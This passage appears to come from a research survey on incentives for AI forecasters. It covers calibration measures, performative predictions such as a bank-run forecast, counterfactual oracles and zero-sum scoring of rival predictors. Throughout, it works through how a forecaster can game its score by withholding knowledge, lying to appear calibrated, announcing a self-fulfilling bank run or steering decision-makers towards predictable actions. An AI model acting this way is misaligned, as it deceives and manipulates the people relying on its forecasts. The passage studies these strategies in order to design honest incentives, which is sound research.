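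Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor can give the judge any pattern of beliefs that averages 30%, the share of defendants who are guilty. The AI forecaster's reports must also average 30% if they are calibrated, so no more than 0.3/0.5 = 60% of defendants can get a report of 50% or more. If the court acted only on reports of 90% or more, the limit would be 33%. A calibration check therefore restricts the forecaster, which could otherwise report 50% for everyone. But the court is worse off than Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, because it may believe that the forecaster has told it everything.

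The forecaster also has wide discretion over which innocent defendants to put under suspicion. It can choose 30 of the 70 in about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ ways, all with the same calibration error and the same Brier score. It could choose people from a neighborhood it disfavored. Separate calibration checks for each neighborhood would prevent this. If each of two neighborhoods has 50 defendants, of whom 15 are guilty, and all 30 innocent suspects come from the first, then 15 of the 45 people given a 50% probability there are guilty, while all 15 in the second are. But the forecaster could pass both checks by choosing 15 innocent people from each neighborhood, and 60 defendants would still be under suspicion.

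A strictly proper rule penalizes this. Under the Brier score, each report of 50% adds 0.25 to the forecaster's penalty compared with telling the truth. To add one innocent suspect and stay calibrated, it must also lower its report for one guilty defendant from 100% to 50%, so each extra suspect adds 0.5. Without the calibration check, the increase would be only 0.25. A forecaster will therefore withhold what it knows only if it values an extra suspect at more than 0.5, a stronger interest than was needed to move a report by a few points in the previous section.

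But the evaluator sees only a Brier score of 0.15. An honest forecaster with evidence that cleared 40 defendants and no evidence about the other 60 would have given the same reports and got the same score. Reporting 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21, so both forecasters appear to have some skill. Foster and Vohra make a similar point about the log score. A test could pass a forecaster whose score matched the best attainable score, but the evaluator would have to know that best score. They conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one on its own.

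Training has an advantage over auditing here. If a model in training ever reports 100% for defendants it knows to be guilty, its score improves and the training reinforces those reports, even though the developers don't know what the best score is. This correction doesn't happen if the model never makes such reports.

### Calibration measures that reward lying

A calibration check can even favor dishonest reports from a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of this problem and found it in nearly all the measures in use. The best known of these measures is the expected calibration error, the average gap between reports and frequencies, which researchers also used for the language models described earlier. Here each distinct reported probability forms its own group.

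In their example, days come in blocks of three. The first day's weather is a coin toss, the second is certain to be dry and the third is certain to be wet. An honest forecaster forecasts a 50%, 0% and 100% chance of rain. Over 300 days, the 100 coin-toss days will rarely include exactly 50 wet ones. The count is typically off by about four days, which gives a calibration error of 4/300, or about 0.013.

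A dishonest forecaster can reduce its calibration error to zero. If the first day of a block is wet, it says 50% again on the second day, which it knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, it says 50% again on the third day, which it knows will be wet. It then rains on exactly half of the days given a 50% forecast. These lies double its Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167, so it ranks above the honest forecaster on calibration but below it on the Brier score.

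Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, found that calibration measures also reward forecasters for withholding what they know. Under every calibration measure known at the time, replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes, and often reduces it. In one example, the true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster who knows them gives each probability only once, so the measure compares each forecast with a single outcome, and the expected calibration error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an error close to zero if there are many questions.

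Researchers would like a measure that is truthful, complete and sound. A measure is truthful if honest reports have the lowest expected error, complete if a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, and sound if a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses will average 0.25 no matter how many tosses there are.

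Hartline and colleagues designed the first measure that is perfectly truthful, complete and sound. It picks a random cutoff between 0 and 1 and divides the T forecasts into those below the cutoff and those at or above it. In each group it adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by T², averaged over all possible cutoffs. If the true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value is

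(the same calculation with true probabilities in place of outcomes) + (1/T²) Σ p_t(1 − p_t).

As in the proof for the Brier score, the first part is zero if the reports are honest, and the second part does not depend on them.

This works only if the forecaster submits all its forecasts before learning any outcomes. In the example with blocks of three days, the dishonest forecaster uses each outcome to decide where to lie next. Haghtalab and colleagues made this strategy less rewarding by measuring calibration on a random selection of the days, so the forecaster doesn't know which past gaps will count. Under their measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found two other incentives to misreport that random selection does not remove.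 They occur in a measure based on how well forecasts serve people's decisions, and one encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful. Suppose ten days with a 50% chance of rain are followed by ten days on which rain is certain. The first ten days have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being dry, and an honest forecaster's 50% forecasts would then look badly wrong. If it keeps saying 50% for the next ten days, its record will look perfect because it rained on half of the twenty days, and a measure that rewards calibrated records will tend to give the lie a better score than the truth. Because such runs are rare, the incentive to lie can be very weak. Gokul and colleagues built measures that subtract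 an allowance for bad luck and add a small Brier penalty. As the number of forecasts grows, the most a forecaster can gain by lying, as a proportion of its error, shrinks almost exponentially.

These measures remove most of the reward for lying, but they do little to discourage withholding. If the court's 100 defendants were 1,000 people drawn at random, the expected error under Hartline and colleagues' measure would be 0 for the honest forecaster and 0.00015 for the one that withholds. (If the withholding forecaster could see the whole list and match guilty and innocent suspects exactly, it would also get 0.) The expected Brier scores would be 0 and 0.15, a gap a thousand times as large. Every complete measure has this weakness, because a forecaster that withholds in this way is calibrated, and completeness requires a calibrated forecaster's error to shrink to zero.

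## A bank-run forecast that changes the chance of a bank run

A newspaper's AI forecaster publishes its probability that a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to take their money out, so a higher figure makes a run more likely. The proofs in the first section held the event's probability fixed while the report varied, but here the probability changes with the report. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy explicitly assumed no such influence in 1956. Most later work on scoring rules has made the same assumption.

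The bank example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They suppose that publishing a forecast x makes the chance of a run

f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after its own effect on the outcome, so f(x) = x. This happens at 10%, 60% and 90%, where one of the brackets is zero. All three are honest reports, because a forecaster that publishes one of them believes it.

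The expected Brier penalty has the same two parts as in the original proof, with f(x) in place of p:

f(x)(1 − f(x)) + (x − f(x))².

The first part comes from uncertainty about the event. Previously no report could change it, but now the forecaster can lower it by making the event more predictable.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Penalty from uncertainty | Penalty from inaccuracy | Total expected penalty |
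|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |

The forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing that a run is certain. The bank would still have a 5.4% chance of escaping one, so the forecast would be false. It would also be disastrous for the bank, which an honest forecast of 10% would have left fairly safe. Even if the forecaster had to stay below 60%, it would score best by saying 3%, when the chance of a run would be 8.2%.

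The log score rules out a claim of certainty, but the forecaster still does best by reporting about 97%, which makes the real chance of a run about 94%.

### Accuracy and predictability

The bank is an extreme case, but much weaker influences also make dishonesty pay. Suppose the honest forecast of some event is 30%, and each 10 points added to the forecast raise the real chance by 2 points. The influence is then 0.2, and f(x) = 0.3 + 0.2(x − 0.3). The expected Brier penalty works out as

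0.24 − 0.28x + 0.6x²,

which is lowest at x = 0.28/1.2 = 0.233. The forecaster says 23.3% and the actual chance is 28.7%. Its expected penalty falls from 0.210 to 0.207, so it gains little, but it has no outside interest in the event at all.

The curve G from the first section shows where the temptation comes from. As the report x changes, the slope of the expected score is

G″(x)(f(x) − x) + f′(x)G′(x).

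The first term pulls the report towards the actual chance. In the second term, f′ is the strength of the forecast's influence. G′(x) is the forecaster's score if the event happens minus its score if it doesn't, so it measures the stake in the event that the forecaster acquires by reporting x. Under the Brier score this stake is 2x − 1. A forecaster that reports 30% receives a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so it is better off by 0.4 if the event doesn't happen.

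At an honest report the first term is zero and only the stake is left. A small step away from honesty therefore gains more than it loses, because the accuracy penalty starts out flat. The forecaster keeps going until the two terms cancel, at

x − f(x) = f′(x)G′(x)/G″(x).

For the event above, this is 0.2 × (−0.533)/2, or −5.3 percentage points. If the influence were 0.375 or more, the best report would be 0%.

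Some forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) includes a model of elections in which a confident forecast makes the race closer because the favorite's supporters stay at home. Suppose the favorite would have an 80% chance of winning after a forecast of 50%. By Chan's formula, the honest forecast is about 73%. But the best forecast under the Brier score is 68%, which leads more supporters to vote and raises the favorite's real chance to 76%.

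### How far the best report can stray

The equation above implies that a report strictly between 0 and 1 can be both honest and best only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the forecaster has no stake there. Under the Brier score, the stake disappears only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the influence curve is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the probability that any report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and best is zero. They also prove that changing the scoring rule doesn't help in general. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct an influence curve for which that forecast is the only honest one, yet a false forecast scores better.

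Under the Brier score, the best report on a yes/no question differs from the actual chance by at most half the influence (the steepest slope of f). Under the log score, the limit is about 0.22 times the influence. An influence of 0.2 can therefore cause an error of up to 10 percentage points under the Brier score and about 4.5 under the log score. The Brier error reaches 10 points when the honest forecast is 12.5%. The forecaster then scores best by reporting 0%, although the actual chance after that report is 10%.

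Using such a limit requires knowing how strong the influence is, and there is little evidence about that. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that prediction-market prices are most likely to change events once everybody knows that everybody else has seen them, but says that researchers cannot yet separate the effect of the prices from that of the surrounding news. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) predicted that AI forecasts would gain influence as they approached the accuracy of the best human forecasters. The best bots on Metaculus have since approached that accuracy.

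For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. They choose a curve whose slope grows exponentially, G′(x) = e^(Kx), so G′/G″ is 1/K everywhere. If the influence is at most 0.2, setting K = 20 keeps the error within one percentage point. In the 30% example, the forecaster would say 31.25% and the actual chance would be 30.25%.

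The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven. With K = 20, a small misreport lowers the expected score 28 times as much near 67% as near 50%, and over 300 million times as much near 99% as near 1%. Halving the permitted error squares these ratios. A model trained on this rule might learn to forecast well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with a similar guarantee, the stakes grow exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

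With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. Under any rule, some influences of a given strength will cause an error, and for weak influences this error is roughly proportional to the strength.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with five outcomes, the Brier score and random linear influences, abandoning 52 that took more than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the best report and the actual probabilities was 0.100, which is like moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of these runs had errors between 0.042 and 0.138. The simulated influences were strong, averaging about 0.56, and a real forecaster might have much less influence. But the strength of the influence predicted the error only loosely. The honest forecast's distance from giving every outcome an equal chance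 mattered more.

Chan considers adding an audit that fines the forecaster in proportion to the squared gap between its report and the probability the event would otherwise have had. A larger fine moves the forecaster's optimal report closer to that probability, but the two are equal only at 50%. Reporting honestly is optimal if the forecaster receives a flat fee and the fine is its only incentive. However, the auditor must then be more likely to catch a larger lie, which requires some idea of the true probability. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

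### When no honest forecast exists

If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which f jumps and has no fixed point. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which would otherwise be certain. If the forecast is above 50%, no wave comes, and if it is 50% or lower, a wave does, so every possible forecast is wrong.

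They solve this by asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without it. The correct answers are 0% and 100%, and publishing them changes neither, because the forecast affects the wave only through the officials' decision.

But conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because only the option that people choose produces an outcome to score. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, a decision-maker picks whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision-maker picks the first project and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 20% for the first project and 25% for the second, the decision-maker picks the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The first project is then never carried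 out, so nobody can check its false forecast against an outcome.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant score, solves this problem in general. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. Another approach is to reward the forecaster according to how the decision turns out. If the reward is 1 when the chosen project succeeds, honesty earns 0.5 on average and the lie earns 0.25. This reward alone leaves the forecaster a lot of discretion, since any pair of forecasts that ranks the first project higher earns the same. Boeken and colleagues remove some of that discretion by adding a strictly proper score for the chosen project, small enough that recommending the worse project is never worthwhile. To set the size of this score, the decision-maker must know roughly how much better the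 best option is. The forecaster can still give any figure for the second project that is below its figure for the first.

Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the reward for predictability from the score itself. The Brier penalty adds uncertainty to inaccuracy, so an organizer who could estimate the uncertainty could subtract it. This takes at least two outcomes under the same forecast. Suppose the published forecast x applies to two similar banks, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a run and 0 for no run. Their estimate then simplifies to

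(y₁ − x)(y₂ − x).

If the two banks' outcomes are independent, the expected penalty is (f(x) − x)². Any honest forecast then has an expected penalty of zero, while announcing that a run is certain has an expected penalty of 0.003, so the forecaster no longer gains by causing a panic. If a run on one bank always set off a run on the other, y₁ and y₂ would be equal, and the formula would reduce to the Brier penalty. The method therefore suits forecasts about thousands of separate borrowers better than forecasts about a financial crisis.

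### Training that takes the outcome as given

Work on performative prediction, which became a field of machine learning in 2020, distinguishes two aims. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score, counting its effect on the outcome. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that this one produced. For the bank, a forecast of 100% is optimal, while forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are stable. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, so stability is the better aim if we want honest forecasts. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) says that most papers in the field have pursued stability and only a few have pursued optimality.

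Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* explains how training can reach stable forecasts. The forecaster publishes a forecast, the outcome arrives, and the training algorithm computes which way the forecast should have moved to score better on that outcome. It treats the outcome as given, even though a different forecast might have changed it. The formula for the slope therefore keeps the accuracy term, G″(x)(f(x) − x), and drops the term containing the forecaster's stake. The remaining term is zero only at a fixed point.

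If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one training reaches. Suppose each new forecast for the bank equals the actual chance of a run that the last one produced. A forecaster that starts at 50% moves to 48%, then 45%, and eventually to 10%, while one that starts at 70% climbs to 90%. A forecaster that instead picked the honest forecast with the best Brier score would find 10% and 90% tied, and could choose between a low and a high chance of a run for reasons of its own. Other rules would break the tie. For example, the rule built from the curve p³ in the first section would favor 90%, because it gives an honest forecast of 90% an expected score of 0.729 and one of 10% a score of 0.001. Training that takes outcomes as given doesn't rank the fixed points, but it can still end at 90%. A design described later leaves the choice to outside code.

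Ordinary supervised training, which adjusts a model towards recorded outcomes, already treats outcomes as fixed. The reinforcement learning used for many of the language models described earlier instead reinforces whichever reports score best, so it would favor announcing that a run is certain if the reports affected the outcomes. Those models mostly learned from past events, which they could not affect. Treutlein and Hudson warn that developers can also bring the incentive back through their own choices. Suppose a developer trains twenty forecasters to be stable, publishes their forecasts, and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. If one of them happens to announce that runs are certain, it will average a penalty of 0.054 while the forecasters that report honestly average 0.09 or more, so the developer will keep it.

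Recent results suggest that stability is easy to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an online learning algorithm converges to a stable solution, which may be a random mixture of models, if its average loss on the data it receives approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Many standard algorithms have this property. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly show that the price in a prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader holds only a small share of the market.

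*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. A 90% forecast of a bank run is accurate in this sense if a run follows, even though the run is a bad outcome. Tests of accuracy can also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that affect both the people they learn from and the wider population. In the worst case, the first group makes the predictions come true while the population does the opposite, so a model can look accurate on its existing users and be wrong about everyone else.

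### Scored only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed cutting the link between the forecast and the outcome that determines its score. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. After their counterfactual oracle writes an answer, there is a small chance that the system hides it from everyone. If it does, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

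The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Its best report is the probability of a run given that nobody sees the report, and this probability doesn't depend on what the report says. The original proof applies again, so the oracle gains nothing by announcing that a run is certain.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the network's prediction stayed hidden, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but it kept making errors in the public cases. For the best company it would predict 25, and publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 32.5. An accurate public forecast would have been 43.75, because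 0.7 × 25 + 0.6 × 43.75 = 43.75.

The oracle thus estimates the chance of a run if nobody published a forecast, which may not be the chance a reader has in mind. Suppose that chance is 30%. The oracle reports 30%, and once depositors have read the forecast, the chance is 24.6% according to the formula. For some purposes, the chance without a published forecast is more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want the answer to prevent what it predicts. A city council deciding whether to repair a levee needs to know how likely the levee is to fail if nobody acts on a warning.

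The design also limits which questions are worth asking. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work learns something only if somebody still tries the treatment and records the result whenever the system hides the answer. Scores are also scarce, since getting 500 scored answers takes 50,000 questions if the system hides one answer in a hundred.

Using more than one oracle can also cause problems. If people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle can predict this. Its best report then accounts for the second oracle's answer, so the outcome again depends on a published forecast. Separate companies could recreate the problem by accident if each hid its own oracle's answers at different times. Rubi and Johannes conclude that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that this depends on how the oracles interact and on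 how the trained model represents the case in which nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but allows the oracle to choose only from a short list, so it can't write anything manipulative. This wouldn't help the bank. If the only permitted answers were "run" and "no run", answering "run" would make a run 94.6% likely and answering "no run" would make it 8.1% likely, so either answer would probably come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call questions like this the worst to ask such an oracle. They recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle replies.

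### Forecasters who can act on the event

A forecaster may also be able to change the outcome after reporting. Suppose an employee is paid by the Brier score to forecast whether a project will finish late, and she can delay it by working slowly. If she reports an 80% chance of a late finish, her penalty will be 0.04 if the project is late and 0.64 if it is on time, which gives her a reason to delay it. If she loses nothing by working slowly, her best plan is to report 100% and then make sure the project is late. Her forecast is honest because she expects to make it true, unlike the announcement that a bank run is certain.

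Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worked out which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding such behavior in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. For a yes/no question, one simple rule is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 if the project finishes on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an employee who doesn't influence the outcome still does best by reporting honestly. The Brier score alone can be at most 1 higher for a late finish than for an on-time one, so with the bonus she never gains by working slowly.

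Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a scheme that never rewards harmful actions costs more than one without this protection by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. If any one of them could delay the project, each must be offered a bonus large enough to remove the incentive to do so.

The same bonus would protect the bank without making the forecaster honest. If the newspaper's forecaster earned 1 whenever no run occurred, it would stop forecasting a run with certainty, and the forecast that earned it the most would be about 2%. Publishing that forecast would make the real chance of a run 8.1%, which is close to the lowest that any forecast can produce. But an insurer who relied on the 2% would set aside too little money.

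An AI forecaster that only reports probabilities can still use later forecasts to influence events it has already forecast. If it said in January that a bank had a 90% chance of failing by December, its score for that forecast will be 0.8 higher if the bank fails than if it survives. When someone asks in June how safe the bank's deposits are, a pessimistic answer could help cause the failure. The forecaster has no reason to help its January forecast in this way if it cares only about the score for the answer it is giving. Armstrong and O'Rourke require their short-list oracle to be short-sighted in this sense, and Rubi and Johannes think an oracle quite likely needs to be so to be safe.

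## Two predictors scored against each other

People often ask for forecasts to help them make a decision. They can ask for a forecast conditional on each possible action and compare the answers, but as the previous section explained, the forecaster may then lie to steer them towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the unit asks for a single figure, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care. The forecaster can still gain by misreporting if the unit asks for two figures, one with the care and one without. If the forecaster is honest, the unit provides the care, and the forecast of 20% has an expected log score of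 −0.50. If the forecaster says that 95% would die even with the care, the unit withholds the care. The forecast of 90% then has an expected score of −0.33, and nobody tests the false figure of 95%.

The previous section's example of two projects, with chances of success of 50% and 25%, comes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. With the log score, honesty earns ln 0.5 = −0.693. Saying 20% for the first project gets the second one chosen and earns

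0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can fix this for a single forecaster.

### Two remedies for a single forecaster

One remedy, from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by Chen, Kash and colleagues, is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance, instead of always taking the one that looks best. The forecaster's score is then divided by the chance of the action taken. Suppose the project that looks better is chosen with 90% probability and the other with 10%. The other project's score is multiplied by ten but counts only one time in ten, so the forecaster expects the sum of its scores on both projects, whichever looks better. An honest forecaster expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, while one that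 says 20% for the first project expects −1.479.

This means the decision-maker sometimes takes the worse project, which lowers the average chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires some chance of taking every action, including disastrous ones. That chance can be tiny, but the score for an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken is multiplied by 1,000, and the most the decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Hudson adds that people may be unable to commit to taking a terrible action if a random draw selects it, and that an AI system would need a huge amount of training data to learn from very rare choices.

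The other remedy, as in the previous section, is to pay more for better outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on. An expert who recommends the project with a 50% chance of success will buy 50 shares, because the next one would cost more than it is worth, so the number of shares reveals the probability. The 50 shares cost $12.75 and pay $25 on average, for an expected profit of $12.25, compared with $3 for recommending the 25% project.

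Othman and Sandholm had already found a rule of this kind for projects that either succeed or fail, and Chen and Kash (2011) extended it to more outcomes in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. A forecaster that reports a probability r of success for the chosen project scores 2r − r² if the project succeeds and −r² if it fails. This equals one point for success minus the Brier penalty. Damani and colleagues later used the same reward to train language models, with the model's possible answers in place of the projects.

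Paying in shares leaves the expert some discretion when there are more than two outcomes. If a certain profit of $50,000 and an even chance of $100,000 or nothing are worth the same to a firm, the expert can report either. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is unavoidable. A payment scheme that always makes the best recommendation optimal cannot also strictly reward honesty about anything beyond that action's expected value. Any further reward for accuracy could lead the expert to recommend a predictable action over a good one. Under the Brier score, for example, an action that is certain to end badly would earn a perfect score, while an action with ten equally likely good results would score poorly. (Boeken and colleagues' small accuracy bonus avoids this only by relying on extra knowledge about the options.)

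Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that if several experts advise the firm, the firm generally cannot let any of them bet against its success. Somebody also has to put a value on the outcome, which is easy for a firm that wants profits but much harder for someone who wants an AI system to take account of everything people care about.

### Adding a rival

Hudson keeps the symmetric rule and the firm choice of the best-looking action, but adds at least one more predictor. Zero-sum scoring pays each predictor its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With n predictors, and s standing for a strictly proper score on the action taken, predictor i receives

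sᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over its rivals. The payments always add up to zero. Metaculus's Peer score has the same form.

The decision-maker also needs a way to choose when the predictors disagree. Hudson's main proposal is to be optimistic, believing the most favorable forecast for each action and then taking the action that looks best. Here is Othman and Sandholm's example again, with an honest rival who forecasts 50% and 25%.

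| Predictor's reports for the two projects | Project chosen | Its expected log score | Rival's expected log score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (honest) | First | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | First | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| 50%, 60% | Second | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

Understating the first project's chances no longer works, because the decision-maker believes the rival's 50%. The liar is scored on its own 20% and loses by 0.223. Overstating the second project's chances does change the decision, but that project then goes ahead and the liar is scored on its false forecast. In the intensive care example, a predictor that said 95% would die with the extra care would lose to an honest rival by 1.91.

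The subtraction removes the reward for steering the decision towards predictable actions. If the decision-maker switches to an action that is easier or harder to predict, the scores of two equally honest predictors change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays zero. Each predictor still has a reason to be accurate about whichever action goes ahead, because its own score is strictly proper and it can't change the other's score on that action.

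Scoring two predictors against each other is different from the group comparison in GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, although GRPO also subtracts an average. If each of a model's sampled answers led to its own decision, the answers would be scored on different actions, and an answer that produced a predictable action would still have an advantage.

### Why a lie cannot last

The table assumes the rival is honest, but both predictors might lie. Hudson's main theorem covers this case by considering equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. It assumes all the predictors know the true probabilities. Under the zero-sum rule and the optimistic decision rule, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it.

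The proof starts by showing that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. An honest predictor's expected score is never below zero, because no rival's forecast can have a better expected score than the truth. A predictor with a negative expected score could therefore do better by switching to honest forecasts, so no predictor has a negative expected score in equilibrium. Since the scores add up to zero, none can have a positive one either.

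Next, suppose a predictor has exaggerated, so that some action looks better than the best action really is. The decision-maker will choose an exaggerated action. The other predictor can then report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the optimistic rule still follows the exaggerated forecast. Its expected score will be higher than the exaggerating predictor's and above zero, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

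In the remaining case, no predictor exaggerates, but at least one understates how good the best action is. Its rival can get that action chosen by predicting accurately, and then outscores it, so this is not an equilibrium either.

In the example, suppose both predictors say 20% for the first project and 25% for the second. The decision-maker picks the second project and both score zero. But either predictor could change its forecast for the first project to 50%. The decision-maker would then pick the first project, and that predictor would score 0.223.

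The optimistic rule is hard to follow when predictors disagree, because it ignores the less favorable forecast. Hudson shows that a decision-maker with exactly two predictors can average their forecasts instead, if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition that every expected-utility maximizer meets. Averaging can fail with three or more predictors, because a single honest one may be unable to raise the average enough for an action that all the others have understated. The decision-maker can also pick one predictor at random and follow its forecasts.

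Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule that gives the same guarantee under some decision rule must be a proper score minus the rivals' average, apart from an added term that depends only on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. The theorem does not rule out schemes that give the predictors different jobs, since those are not symmetric.

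### Forecasts for the actions not taken

The guarantee is weaker for the other actions. Nobody scores the forecasts about them, so a predictor usually has no reason to be honest in those forecasts, though it has no reason to lie either.

Very large lies are still risky. Suppose one predictor in the example reports 5% for the second project, whose true chance is 25%. Its rival can report just over 50%, which gets that project chosen. The rival's report is also false, but it has a better expected log score than 5%. The same response beats any report below about 8%, so in equilibrium the reports for the second project can be anything from about 8% to 50%. With the Brier score they can be anything from 0% to 50%, because 0% is no further from the true 25% than 50% is.

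This range matters if the decision-maker also wants to use the forecasts for untaken actions. Hudson considers a developer who trains an AI system to act by having it propose several actions and rewarding those with good predicted results. False forecasts for the untaken actions would then train the system incorrectly.

The decision-maker could remove the discretion by always choosing an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. The only equilibrium is then for every predictor to be honest about every action. But this result assumes that every predictor knows the exact probabilities. With even slight errors, the predictors would disagree about almost every action, and the choice would have nothing to do with which action was best.

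A more practical option is to choose at random among the actions that look acceptable. Hudson proves that, under some conditions on how the decision-maker randomizes, the predictors must then be honest about every action that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this one never requires the decision-maker to risk a disastrous action. Predictors can still misstate how bad a rejected action would be, but not by enough to make it look acceptable.

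The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A predictor could still influence what the diner orders, and so the outcome of its own forecast. More detail reduces this influence but makes the list longer. The diner can search a long list by repeatedly dividing it in half, asking what would follow from continuing the search in each half, and keeping the better one. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options. The diner can even use just one comparison, by first asking a predictor which option they will end up choosing and then comparing that option with all the rest.

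### Experiments with a small network

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on a simulated decision-maker with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A neural network with random settings determined each outcome's true probability based on the action and eight other variables. The decision-maker was more likely to take actions that looked better, but did not always take the one that looked best.

Hudson used the log score to train models to predict the outcomes. The training accounted for how each forecast changed the decision, so it rewarded models for steering the decision-maker towards predictable actions. One group of models had no protection against this incentive. A second used zero-sum scoring against a frozen copy with identical forecasts. The third used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model and score them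 against each other.

The unprotected models became the most accurate about the action taken, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the quality of the decisions stopped improving. Under both forms of zero-sum scoring, accuracy and decision quality kept rising. Hudson explains that manipulation reinforces itself, because once a forecast for some action is badly wrong, the model scores better by keeping that action from being chosen, so training has little chance to correct the forecast.

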